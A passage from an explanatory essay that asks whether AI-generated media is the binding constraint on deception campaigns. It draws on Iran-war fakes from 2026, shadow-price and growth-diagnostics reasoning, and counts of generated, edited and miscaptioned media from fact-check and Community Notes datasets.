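# Is synthetic media the binding constraint on AI-enabled deception campaigns?

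## Deception campaigns and the kinds of misleading media

A deception campaign is an organised effort to make a chosen audience believe something false, for political, financial or other ends. Such campaigns are much older than computers, and so is doctored evidence. For example, Joseph Stalin's retouchers airbrushed the police chief Nikolai Yezhov out of a 1937 photograph after he fell from power. In the 2020s, generative AI models became able to produce a realistic picture, video or voice from a short written request. Many people who study or regulate online deception expect it to do more harm as these models improve. Others doubt this because campaigns have never seemed to lack pictures. The two groups disagree about whether synthetic media is the binding constraint on campaigns, meaning the limit that, if loosened, would make them more effective.

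The war on Iran illustrates the disagreement. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and several Gulf states. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) reported that within days, social media users were passing off old images, video game scenes and AI-generated combat clips as current footage.

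Accounts associated with the Iranian government shared an AI-generated clip of a crowd in Bahrain looking up at a burning high-rise as evidence of a successful strike. The Journal's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026) pointed out two cars that seemed stuck together and a man whose elbow moved through a backpack. Another clip, supposedly of explosions in Tel Aviv, showed a warehouse fire in China in 2015. *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that the charity had already seen the clip with a Tel Aviv caption in October 2024, and earlier still after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A third clip, which drew over seven million views on X as footage of an American warship shooting down an Iranian jet, came from the combat simulation game War Thunder. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas,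 reposted it with the words "Bye bye" and later deleted the post. According to PC Gamer's *A War Thunder clip shared on social media*, the ship was the USS Tennessee, which left service in 1947, and the "Iranian" jet looked like a German fighter of the Second World War.

### Synthetic, edited and miscaptioned media

Synthetic media means images, video or audio that a generative AI model made, wholly or in part. The Bahrain high-rise is a plain example.

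Edited media is authentic material that someone altered with ordinary tools, for instance by cropping, splicing or slowing it down. During the war, an account posing as MizarVision, a Shanghai satellite-imagery company, posted a picture of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery under several plumes of smoke. Fact-checkers at the German broadcaster DW matched the oil tanks to the real site on Google Earth and concluded that someone had cloned the plumes onto the picture (*Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict*, 2026), an edit that doesn't require AI.

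Miscaptioned media, also called out-of-context media, is authentic material that someone presents with a false time, place, subject or meaning. The recording of the Chinese warehouse fire is an example, because it was unaltered and only its caption was false.

Researchers who count misleading media use much the same classes but draw the main division in different places. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorts more than 150,000 pairs of posts and corrections from Community Notes into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated. Community Notes is a system in which users of X write corrections, which X shows under a post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a large survey of fact checks, mainly distinguishes content manipulation, in which someone has altered or synthesised the pixels, from context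 manipulation, in which someone makes a false claim about what an image shows or where it came from. One example of context manipulation is a picture of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore, captioned as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya. *AMMeBa* allows one image to fall under both headings, whereas *The Synthetic Media Shift* gives each post a single label.

Real cases do not always fit these categories neatly. Early in the war, the official account of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a 72-second video in which he called on Iranians to take to the streets. He spoke in Farsi, a language he does not know. Fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the picture was real and the voice AI-generated, according to *AI on the frontlines*, a round-up from the European Broadcasting Union. The video counts as synthetic because a model made part of it. But the message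 was apparently Netanyahu's own, and the video misled viewers only by suggesting that he had spoken it in Farsi.

A photograph of an American pilot in Kuwait lies on the border between synthetic and edited media. The pilot is kneeling in front of a local man after parachuting from his jet, and he seems to have four fingers on each hand. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes how AFP's fact-checkers found Google's invisible AI watermark in the image, as well as a blurry earlier version on Telegram that seemed to be genuine. A video and satellite imagery supported the event itself. Someone had apparently used AI to sharpen a poor photograph, as people have long done with ordinary software. The result is still synthetic under the definition, because the model added detail that the original lacked. The claim that went with this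 picture was true, but an AI version of a photograph of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq gave a false impression of the strike by showing a far bigger blaze and smoke column than the original.

The War Thunder clip is a hard case for the definition of miscaptioned media. The battle it shows never happened, but the clip is an authentic recording of a game, and the falsehood lay in what people said it was. Dufour and colleagues count a false claim about an image's nature as a context manipulation, so the clip is miscaptioned by their standard. The classification matters because games have given campaigns a supply of invented combat scenes without any generative model.

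A single post can also combine several of these. The Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, published "before and after" satellite images of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. DW found that the "before" image was a genuine Google Earth picture of a US naval base in Bahrain, and that the "after" image was AI-generated. Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, so the post used a miscaptioned picture and a synthetic one to support a claim that was wrong about the place but partly right about the event. The three labels describe how a file was made and presented, and they don't measure how false its message is or how much harm it does.

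### What a campaign needs

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the sharer's intention, and disinformation is content that someone spreads to mislead. Dufour and colleagues note that some researchers treat the two as separate categories, while others treat disinformation as the deliberate kind of misinformation. A deception campaign is organised disinformation, but people outside the campaign who sincerely believe its content may do much of the spreading.

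PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, reported that many of the accounts behind the false posts about Iran had no established link to the Iranian regime. Some belonged to people who wanted clicks. Others posted parody, which viewers can mistake for the real thing, as Ward (2026) pointed out in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media*. Intent is hard to infer from a post, and Dufour and colleagues did not try to record it, so their figures cover misinformation in general, not only campaigns.

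An organised campaign has to complete a series of steps, starting with choosing a goal. Pro-Iranian accounts exaggerated the damage from Iran's strikes, and Moustafa Ayad of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, told AFP that the aim seemed to be to wear down enemies. Other posters wanted money. X pays creators according to engagement, which *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) described as an incentive to publish misleading or invented material.

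The campaign then needs content, meaning a claim and usually something to support it. Melanie Smith, also of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, said that state actors have a clear narrative and that the videos "are just used to support some kind of statement". Campaigns use image, video and voice generators mostly at this step.

A campaign needs accounts or outlets to publish its content, preferably ones that look trustworthy. The fake MizarVision account used stolen logos. In *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), open-source intelligence analyst Tal Hagin said he had seen accounts change identity to suit the latest crisis. Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned network, makes videos that imitate news outlets and intelligence agencies. A state can also use a newspaper it already has, such as the Tehran Times, whose radar post drew more than 950,000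 views.

Reach, the number and kind of people who see the content, depends on more than having an account. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, one of the experts in Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), stressed the role of recommendation algorithms, since no large platform now shows people only what they chose to follow. Automated accounts can make a post look more popular, and a repost by a governor can increase its reach much more.

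The audience must believe the content after seeing it, and view counts are a poor measure of belief. Videos of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln burning at sea were convincing enough that President Trump, by his own account, called his generals to ask whether they were real, and he believed their answer. Most viewers can't check a video this way, and many are barely paying attention. Alexios Mantzarlis, founder of the investigative outlet Indicator, told the Reuters Institute that people scroll past such material and keep a vague impression of it, whether or not it is realistic.

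The last step is action. Operation Overload tried to change how people behaved by circulating a warning, falsely attributed to Israeli intelligence, for Israelis in Germany and the United States to be careful in public or stay indoors. Campaigns differ in how many of these steps they have to complete. A creator who lives on X's revenue share needs enough people to engage with a video but doesn't need anyone to believe it, while a fraudster earns nothing until the victim sends the money.

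### The case for worrying about better generators

In the common threat model, better generators let more people make convincing fakes at lower cost, and those fakes deceive more people and cause more harm.

The World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years, when almost three billion people were due to take part in elections. The Forum said generative AI magnified the risk through cloned voices, counterfeit websites and deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic likenesses of people or events. It bases its rankings on a survey of opinion, so they reflect respondents' fears rather than measured harm. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) still ranked misinformation and disinformation fifth among the risks for 2026 and second among those for 2028.

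The Iran war gave the threat model new support. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify that AI tools can now do in minutes what used to require professional video production. By the fifth day, BBC Verify journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh thought the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated images and videos in a conflict. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, called it "trivial" to mislead people with current AI, and the company announced that creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosure would lose their revenue share for 90 days. That rule covers the Bahrain high-rise video but not the video of a Chinese warehouse fire, which X users had also presented as an Iranian strike.

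### The argument that better generators add little

If a recording from 2015 can still pass for fresh combat footage in one war after another, it is hard to see a shortage of convincing fakes as the thing that held campaigns back. Set out in full, that thought becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Most of the misleading visual content that fact-checkers and other observers record is miscaptioned.
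2. Such counts track harm, so that a kind of media which makes up a small share of the items also does a small share of the damage.
3. Where a campaign used generated material, real or edited material would have served it about as well.
4. Other inputs, such as accounts, reach and a receptive audience, are what limit campaigns.

The argument concludes that better generators add little harm and that detecting synthetic media should not come first among the defences.

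Dufour and colleagues found that context manipulations were in the majority up to November 2023, and Chrysidis and colleagues found that miscaptioned posts were the largest class in notes up to January 2026. Miscaptioned videos also outnumbered AI-generated images in Full Fact's early tally from the Iran war. But these are counts of items, and a thousand posts that nobody saw may matter less than one that reached a head of state. The argument therefore also needs the premise that counts track harm. If they do, synthetic media would account for only a small part of the damage today.

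The premise about substitutes concerns what a campaign could use without a generator. A substitute is a different input that does the same job. For the Bahrain high-rise, an obvious substitute is real footage of a Russian attack on Kyiv, which Full Fact found with a caption calling it an Iranian drone strike on Bahrain. The premise also has to cover the burning Abraham Lincoln, for which a campaign without a generator would have had to make do with images of another ship, an edited picture or video game footage.

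The premise about other inputs concerns what more synthetic media would add in future. If a campaign has few credible accounts, or its audience has already made up its mind, another thousand clips would gain it very little, even if they were increasingly lifelike. Someone who accepts this, or who accepts that substitutes are always available, could reach the conclusion about harm without the counts. The counts would then be evidence only that the people who run campaigns often find real footage good enough.

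The four premises alone don't establish the conclusion about detection, even if all of them are true. They concern the marginal harm of better generators, which is the harm that occurs with the improved tool minus the harm that would have occurred anyway. Detectors also work on the output of today's generators, which could be worth catching even if the next model adds no harm. They may also help confirm that footage is real when someone has called it fake. Ranking detection against other defences also requires evidence on the cost and effectiveness of each. Someone could think that better generators add a great deal of harm and still give detection low priority because the detectors are poor. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on images from X, and every one of them caught a smaller share of the AI-generated images from late 2025 than of those from early 2023.

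## What it means for something to be the binding constraint

In optimisation, the mathematics of getting the best result from limited resources, a constraint binds when its shadow price is above zero. The shadow price is the gain in the best attainable result from loosening a limit by one unit. If V(b) is the best result attainable with b units, the shadow price is V(b + 1) − V(b). This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of a binding constraint, which is any obstacle that matters a lot. UC San Diego's *Linear Programming Notes VI* gives the example of a producer who has 100 units of an ingredient and whose most profitable plan uses only 90. This producer would pay nothing for one more unit, so the ingredient's shadow price is zero. If the best plan instead used all 100 units and one more would bring in an extra $3, the producer would pay up to $3 for it, and that would be its shadow price.

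The lecture notes use "binding" a little more loosely, for any resource that the best plan uses up. But a plan can use up a resource whose shadow price is zero, for instance because another resource runs out at the same time. The stricter meaning, which requires a positive shadow price, is more useful here because the dispute is about what better generators would add.

Synthetic media is a binding constraint on a deception campaign if one more synthetic clip, or a slightly more lifelike one, would increase the campaign's effect on its audience. Whether it binds doesn't depend on what the clip costs to make. Scott Atkinson's reference article *Shadow Prices* explains that a shadow price is a resource's value to the person making the decision, and that it often differs from the market price. A clip that costs a dollar could be worth thousands to one campaign and nothing to another.

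An input can be necessary without binding. The San Diego notes describe a hypothetical diet in which every food with vitamin C contains just as much vitamin E, while people need only half as much E as C. Anyone who eats enough vitamin C then gets more than enough vitamin E and would pay nothing for a vitamin E pill, even though people need the vitamin to live. An input can also be common without binding. Almost every misleading post has a caption, but anyone can type one, so a larger supply of captions wouldn't help a campaign. An input can be important without binding too, because people usually judge importance by the input as a whole, not by the effect of adding more. A campaign might lose most of its audience if it lost all its pictures, yet gain nobody by adding one more.

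### Fixed proportions and substitutes

The simplest model in which only one input binds is a recipe with fixed proportions:

output = min(content, accounts, reach)

Here "min" means the smallest of the three numbers, and each number is how many effective posts that input can support. Suppose a campaign has enough content for 1,000 posts, accounts that can publish 300 before platforms close them, and enough reach for 500. Its output is 300. Doubling the content doesn't change that, so content has a shadow price of zero, while adding enough account capacity for one more post raises output to 301. If the campaign then acquires accounts for 800 posts, output stops at 500 and reach becomes the binding constraint. Economists call a function of this form a Leontief production function.

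Some inputs can replace one another, and then a shortage of one need not hold anything back. Content is like this when a campaign can use either real or generated clips:

content = real clips + generated clips

A campaign with 1,000 suitable real clips has as much content as one with 1,000 generated clips. In practice, the two kinds usually don't substitute one for one. A generated clip might be as useful as two real ones in one campaign and only half as useful as a real one in another, and some campaigns can work only with a fabricated recording.

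Together, the two formulas imply that more synthetic media raises output only if the campaign is short of content and real or edited material cannot fill the gap at a similar cost. Either the premise about substitutes or the premise about other inputs, if true, would therefore be enough to show that synthetic media is not the binding constraint.

### Two invented examples

The formula fixes the supply of each input, but a campaign with money can buy more of what it lacks. Its budget is then the binding constraint, and cheaper content helps by freeing money for the other inputs.

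Suppose a campaign spends $100,000 to reach a million people, or 10 cents per person. Content takes 15% of the budget, and accounts and distribution take the other 85%. The campaign needs content, accounts and distribution in fixed proportions and can buy more of each at the same price. If a generator makes content free, the cost per person falls to 8.5 cents, and the same budget reaches about 1,176,000 people, which is 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times as many. In general, if content makes up a share s of the budget, free content multiplies reach by 1/(1 − s). The multiplier would be 2 for a campaign that spent half its money on content.

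*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) gives a partial estimate of the cost of content, for text. It uses job advertisements and press reports about Russian "troll farms" to put the average cost of a human-written social media post at 44 cents. Musser assumes that a person checks a language model's posts and discards the unusable ones. Because checking is faster than writing, the language model saves money once roughly a quarter of its posts are usable, and a highly reliable one cuts the cost of content by up to 70%. Over ten million posts, a language model with three usable posts in four would save about $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. However, Musser stresses that content may cost some operations less than maintaining fake accounts or finding channels to distribute it. If content were 15% of the budget, as in the invented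 campaign, a 70% saving on it would raise output by only about 12%.

The ceiling of 1.18 assumes that the generator changes only the cost of content. The gain could exceed 1.18 if more lifelike clips persuade more people to share them, or if the generator also reduces the other 85% of costs by supplying faces and life stories for fake accounts. There could also be no gain at all, if platforms close accounts as fast as the campaign opens them and spending more can't buy additional ones.

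The other example concerns substitutes. Suppose that a generated clip of an explosion used to cost $500 in labour and software and now costs $1. Finding an old recording of a real explosion and writing a new caption takes $5 of labour, and viewers find the two equally convincing. Before the price fell, the campaign used old recordings. Now it uses the generator and saves $4 a clip, or $4,000 on a thousand clips. Someone who looked only at the price of generated clips would have calculated a saving of $499,000, which is too high because the campaign was paying only $5 a clip before the price fell.

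Now suppose the campaign needs a recording of a particular official saying something they never said, and no real or edited recording will do. If a clip costs $500 to make, only people who expect to gain more than $500 from it will make one. If it costs $1, a swindler who expects to make $20 from each clip can profit too. The harm comes from a new kind of campaign, which a calculation from budget shares would miss because the swindler previously had no budget.

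### Four tests from growth economics

A campaign's shadow prices do not appear in its accounts. Development economists face a similar problem in working out what holds back a poor country's growth, and they have built a method for it. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued that governments should find the few constraints whose removal would add most to growth, rather than work through long lists of reforms. Those constraints need not be the largest distortions in the economy. Abolishing very high taxes on foreign borrowing, for example, would do little for growth in a country that lacked worthwhile projects to invest in.

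Their framework separates the direct gain from loosening a constraint, called its shadow price, from the knock-on effects on everything else. They focus on direct gains because knock-on effects are hard to predict. Deception campaigns have knock-on effects too. If convincing fakes became common, viewers might distrust all footage. Each new fake would then be less effective, but people could more easily escape blame by calling real evidence fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

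Later work turned the approach into four tests. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) applies them to workers' skills, adapting a list from *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008). The tests concern the input's price, what happens when its supply changes, attempts to get around a shortage, and how well those who need the input least are doing. All four can be applied to deception campaigns with some adjustments.

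One test of whether synthetic media is the binding constraint is how much campaigns will give up to get it. If convincing fabrications are scarce, campaigns should be willing to spend a lot of money or time on them, or take large risks to get them, just as firms bid up wages when skilled workers are scarce. This has to be compared with what campaigns give up for accounts and reach, because a constraint binds only relative to the others. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone rather than to attack, because this limits their legal and reputational risks. For them, using a generated clip deceptively can be risky even if making it costs almost nothing.

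If a constraint is binding, loosening it should increase output. In El Salvador, money sent home by emigrants greatly increased the funds available for investment, but investment hardly changed because domestic saving fell by almost the same amount. Hausmann and colleagues took this as a sign that a lack of savings was not holding the country back. The spread of cheap AI generators is a comparable change for deception campaigns, whose output should be measured by their effect on audiences rather than by how much AI material they publish. A campaign that replaces all its old footage with generated footage but deceives the same number of people has not increased its output. Platforms also changed their rules and payments while generators improved, so even if deception rose, researchers would need a way to separate the effect of generators from the effect of those changes.

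**Do campaigns work around the shortage?** A factory that runs its own power plant is a sign that the public grid is unreliable. Similarly, the clip from the video game War Thunder that circulated during the Iran war suggests that someone wanted footage of an American warship shooting down an Iranian jet and had none. But if game footage is free and fools as many people as a generated battle would, the workaround has removed the constraint. The test therefore depends on how much the workaround costs and how much worse it performs, which also determine whether real footage can replace generated footage.

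If an input is the binding constraint, those who need it least should do best. Hahn's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* relays Ricardo Hausmann's example of animals in the Sahara, where camels, which need little water, thrive and hippopotamuses are scarce. This suggests that water is the binding constraint there. Deception campaigns that get by on rumours, slogans and recycled pictures would be like the camels, and those that need a lifelike recording of a named person doing something invented would be like the hippos. If the first kind flourished and the second was rare before generators became good, the difficulty of fabricating recordings may have held the second kind back.

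The economist Dani Rodrik took the animal example to mean that asking successful firms about their problems can mislead, because they are the ones that coped. Hahn replied that a camel in the desert would still worry about water, and suggested distinguishing the constraints on existing firms from those that keep new firms from appearing. Collections of fact checks have the same limitation as surveys of successful firms. They record campaigns that ran, so they can show a good deal about what limited those campaigns but almost nothing about the ones that never started for lack of a convincing fake.

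Practitioners disagree about how well the method works. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, complained that it seldom yields priorities, because almost any problem looks like a major constraint in some context. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American government aid agency, tried to prevent this in its *Guidelines for Conducting a Constraints Analysis* (2009), which were written for countries seeking its aid and suggest that analysts name only the two to four most important binding constraints. The complaint also applies to deception campaigns, since one can plausibly argue that a campaign is held back by a lack of accounts, money, translation, timing or lifelike video. The tests are most useful when analysts apply all of them to each candidate and compare the results, rather than looking for signs that one favoured candidate binds.

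### Why usage shares are ambiguous

Much of the evidence on synthetic media consists of shares, such as the percentage of misleading images that a model generated. A low share doesn't prove that campaigns don't need generators, and Hausmann and colleagues' comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows why.

Brazil and El Salvador both had low savings, low investment and little schooling in the 1990s, and both grew slowly afterwards, but their interest rates and wage premiums for schooling differed. Brazil's real overnight interest rate was above 30% in 1998, and its educated workers earned about the highest premium in Latin America, because demand for both credit and educated workers exceeded supply. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates among 16 countries in the region, its banks had more money than local borrowers would take, and schooling earned a below-average premium. Savings were scarce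 in Brazil, whereas in El Salvador they were low because investors could find little use for them.

A low share of synthetic media could likewise have either cause. Campaigns may have no use for it, as investors in El Salvador had little use for more savings. Or they may want it but find it too expensive, difficult or risky, in which case a better or cheaper generator would increase its use. Commentators have read the early scarcity of deepfakes both ways. In a 2020 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Tim Hwang asked why a campaign would choose deepfakes over cruder fakes that sometimes work equally well. The New Atlantis, an American journal, quoted his remark that "propagandists are pragmatists" and added that state-backed operators have budgets and deadlines. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) found convincing deepfakes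 "curiously absent" from the early Israel-Hamas war, and gave effort and cost as reasons for using conventional media instead. Later generators reduced both. If effort and cost were the whole explanation, the absence of deepfakes in 2023 was no reason to expect their absence in 2026.

Deepfakes stayed a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed. AI images became more common in disinformation once text-to-image systems were easy to use. Musser inferred that ease of use might influence propagandists more than improvements in underlying capability. If so, "too costly" can mean that a tool takes a specialist a week to set up, even if the software is free.

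The Millennium Challenge Corporation's guidelines describe a check for cases where price and quantity are both low. If interest rates are low and there is little lending, analysts should find out whether businesses don't want loans or banks are turning them away, for instance by looking at how many applications banks refuse. The equivalent for campaigns is to look for people who tried to use a generator and failed, since such attempts sometimes leave traces. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because their operators had asked it for a post and published whatever came back.

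A high share is also hard to interpret. In the invented example with the explosion, a generated clip costs $1 and a real one costs $5, so a campaign trying to save money would switch completely. The share of generated clips would rise from 0% to 100%, and the campaign would save $4 per clip but be no more persuasive. The share would rise just as much if generated clips had let the campaign deceive people it could not deceive before. The share doesn't show whether campaigns chose an input because it worked better or only because it was cheaper. To tell these apart, one needs to know what they would have used otherwise and how well it would have worked.

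### When the binding constraint changes

A constraint can stop binding because it has already been loosened. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, which in Hausmann and colleagues' account got around whatever had been holding it back. Growth then made other constraints, such as weak institutions, more limiting, and a banking crisis ended the boom in 2002. An economist studying the country at the end of that decade would have been wrong to conclude that the original obstacle had never mattered just because it no longer did.

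Better generators could add little from now on for either of two reasons. Fabrication may never have limited campaigns, or it may have limited some of them until the generators of the early 2020s removed the problem. In both cases the next, slightly better generator would add little, but the cases differ in what would happen if existing generators became much harder to use. A shadow price holds only for small changes, according to the San Diego notes. The producer with 100 units of an ingredient can lose 10 without changing the plan, but losing 50 would ruin it. Similarly, a campaign that would gain nothing from better synthetic media might still suffer if it lost the synthetic media it has. How much it would suffer again depends on substitutes. The campaign with the explosion would go back to old footage at an extra $4 a clip, while the swindler could no longer operate.

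The binding constraint also differs between types of campaign, just as Brazil and El Salvador needed different reforms. A state-run newspaper already has an outlet and readers but may be short of pictures that support today's story. A new account on X can have plenty of clips but no audience. A fraudster who wants to imitate a company director on the telephone already knows whom to call but needs a copy of the director's voice.

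Looking at the typical campaign can therefore mislead. Suppose a better generator would make no difference to 95 of 100 campaigns but would let each of the other five do $1 million more damage. The shadow price of synthetic media would be zero for the typical campaign, and a survey that found it unimportant in 95% of cases would be accurate, but the better generator would still cause $5 million of extra harm.

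## How much visual misinformation is generated, edited or miscaptioned

The argument that better generators add little starts with the claim that most of the misleading visual content on record is miscaptioned. Nobody has a random sample of all misleading pictures and videos posted online. Researchers instead count what fact-checkers chose to check, what X users chose to correct, or what turns up in searches of platforms for contentious topics. Wherever they have counted miscaptioned media separately, it has been the largest class by a wide margin. However, several of the newest counts record only whether an item involved AI, and the share that did ranges from almost nothing to about a third.

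### English-language fact-checks up to 2023

AMMeBa is the longest record, but its data collection ended in November 2023. Dufour and colleagues had 83 trained raters label about 136,000 English-language fact-checks from 166 websites. The oldest date from the mid-1990s, but most appeared after 2016. About 80% of recent claims depended on some kind of media. By the end of the period, video featured in more than 60% of these media-based claims, but the detailed labels cover only images. The unit is a claim paired with an image, and the researchers merged duplicates from different fact-checking organisations.

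Context manipulations were the most common type at every point with enough data, and they were still the majority when data collection ended. Content manipulations were the least common type, behind even images with a false claim written on them. AI images were a tiny share of content manipulations until early 2023, then grew very fast. By the end of that year, they were nearly as common as general Photoshop-style edits, and they had overtaken fake news banners well before then.

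Some of that growth came from fact-checkers' interest in AI images. Dufour and colleagues calculated a "Hype Index", the average number of fact-checks per image. For AI images it rose sharply in early 2023, when a generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and it soon fell back to about the level of ordinary edits. Merging duplicates removes the repeated checks of the Pope's picture, but it can't correct for fact-checkers looking harder for other AI images while the subject was in the news.

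Other features of the method push the AI count down. Raters had to treat each fact-check as the truth, so they could label an image as AI only if the article said it was. The researchers noticed some images with signs of AI generation whose fact-checks didn't mention it. Raters also needed the original post, and many posts had disappeared, probably the more harmful ones first. The biggest weakness today is that AMMeBa stops before realistic video generators became widely available. Dufour and colleagues warned that context manipulation might not have remained the majority.

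### Community Notes up to January 2026

Chrysidis and colleagues extend the record by two years, but only for X. To build their dataset, CONVEX, they started with 1.8 million Community Notes that described a post as misleading. They kept the notes that contained words such as "photo" or "footage" and retrieved the posts. This left 66,135 note-post pairs about images and 86,131 about videos.

Software did the labelling. One label came from keywords in the note, such as "reused photo" or "photoshopped". Another came from Gemma 3, a Google model that can read images, which looked at the post, its media and the note. If the two disagreed, the model tried again with the keyword label as a hint, and the majority of the three labels won. The researchers then checked 600 pairs by hand, 100 for each row of this table:

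| Kind of media | Share of its medium | Agreement with manual labels | Virality share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned images | 60.2% | 92% | 0.91 |
| Edited images | 23.3% | 95% | 1.02 |
| AI-generated images | 16.3% | 91% | 1.56 |
| Miscaptioned videos | 75.6% | 91% | 0.97 |
| Edited videos | 9.3% | 88% | 1.13 |
| AI-generated videos | 12.8% | 87% | 1.25 |

Images and videos combined come to about 69% miscaptioned, 15% edited and 14% AI-generated. Labelling errors are too small to change that order. The manual label differed for 9% of the videos labelled "miscaptioned". Even if all of those were AI-generated, the AI-generated share of videos would rise only to about 20%, and the miscaptioned share would still be nearly 69%.

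The last column measures whether a kind of media is more common among viral posts than among posts in general. Chrysidis and colleagues add up each post's reposts, likes and replies and call the top 1% of each month viral. The virality share of a kind of media c is then

V(c) = P(c | viral) / P(c)

which means its share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts. A value of 1 means that it goes viral exactly as often as its numbers would suggest. AI-generated images, at 1.56, were 56% more common among viral image posts than among image posts overall.

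Multiplying V by the overall shares gives an estimate of the makeup of viral posts. AI-generated media would account for about a quarter of viral images and 16% of viral videos, compared with roughly 55% and 73% for miscaptioned media. AI-generated media is therefore a larger share of viral posts than of posts overall, but miscaptioned media is still more common among viral posts. The estimates are rough because V is an average of monthly values and the top 1% of image posts is only about 20 posts a month. The engagement score also excludes views, so it doesn't count people who saw a post without interacting with it.

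The monthly figures begin in May 2023 for images and September 2023 for videos. Miscaptioned media was the most common type throughout, and the volume of edited media hardly changed. AI-generated media rose steadily and then faster, especially in video. The number of AI-generated images in the dataset rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025. Jumps often followed the release of a popular generator, such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 for video. The AI-generated share for the whole period therefore probably understates how common such media was by January 2026.

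CONVEX contains only posts that volunteers on X noticed and wrote notes about, including notes that other users never endorsed. It misses fakes that fooled everyone and posts that were deleted before the researchers tried to retrieve them. It also counts a post once for each note. AI-generated videos averaged 1.61 notes each, against 1.85 for miscaptioned ones, so counting posts instead would probably raise the AI share of videos by one or two percentage points.

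### European fact-checks since October 2025

The EU-funded European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) has the most regular recent figures. EDMO's coordinator told the EESC, an EU advisory committee, that the observatory sends a monthly questionnaire to 55 fact-checking organisations. Between 32 and 38 of them answered in most of the months below. They report how many articles they published and how many of those dealt with content created or manipulated with AI.

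| Month | Fact-checking articles | Articles on AI content | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | – | about 14% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | – | about 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% |
| May 2026 | – | – | about 11% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |

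The approximate shares come from changes reported in later issues. The article totals for November and February are from EDMO (2025) and EDMO's *Rapport mensuel n° 57* (2026).

The share rose steeply over the first four months, then fluctuated, and in June it was only three points above October. October's 12% was already a record, and EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) predicted further increases. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise, creating parallel realities* (2026) then reported another record for December, and January's share was higher still. If each month's articles were a random sample, chance alone could move the share by about two points either way. The swings are larger than that, but they may partly reflect the different set of organisations that answers each month.

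News events probably explain much of the movement. EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026) linked January's peak to the American capture of Venezuela's president, protests in Iran and killings by immigration agents in Minneapolis. All of these set off waves of generated footage, some of it from TikTok accounts trying to earn money from views. The new war on Iran began in March. EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) suggested two causes for April's fall, a lack of big events and the closure of OpenAI's Sora video app. If the second explanation is right, it is weak evidence that access to a convenient tool affects how much generated material circulates, but the two causes coincided, so the series can't separate them. According to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), June's rise was probably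 due to a fashion for AI-generated videos of football fans, many of them sexualised.

These percentages are shares of all fact-checking articles, including those about purely textual claims such as an invented quotation, so the AI share is smaller than it would be among pictures and videos alone. If 80% of the claims involved media, as in AMMeBa, and nearly all the AI content was visual, June's 15% would become about 19% of visual claims and the peak of 20% would become 25%. This correction is rough because the 80% comes from English-language fact-checks up to 2023.

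When several organisations debunk the same video, EDMO's totals include every article, so stories that spread across Europe weigh more than local ones. The size of this effect is unknown, but in some months the widespread stories relied heavily on AI. In October 2025, three of the four most widely circulated false stories used generated pictures or videos of the Louvre theft, Hurricane Melissa, and Ukraine's president in platform shoes. In January, three of the top four involved a mixture of AI-generated and out-of-context footage. EDMO doesn't say how much of each there was, and it publishes no monthly count of miscaptioned or edited media. Its series shows that generated content is a minority of what European fact-checkers deal with, but not what share of the rest is miscaptioned.

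### Weighting by views

EDMO counts articles regardless of how many people saw the false content. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* instead samples posts in proportion to their views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be selected as one with 10,000.

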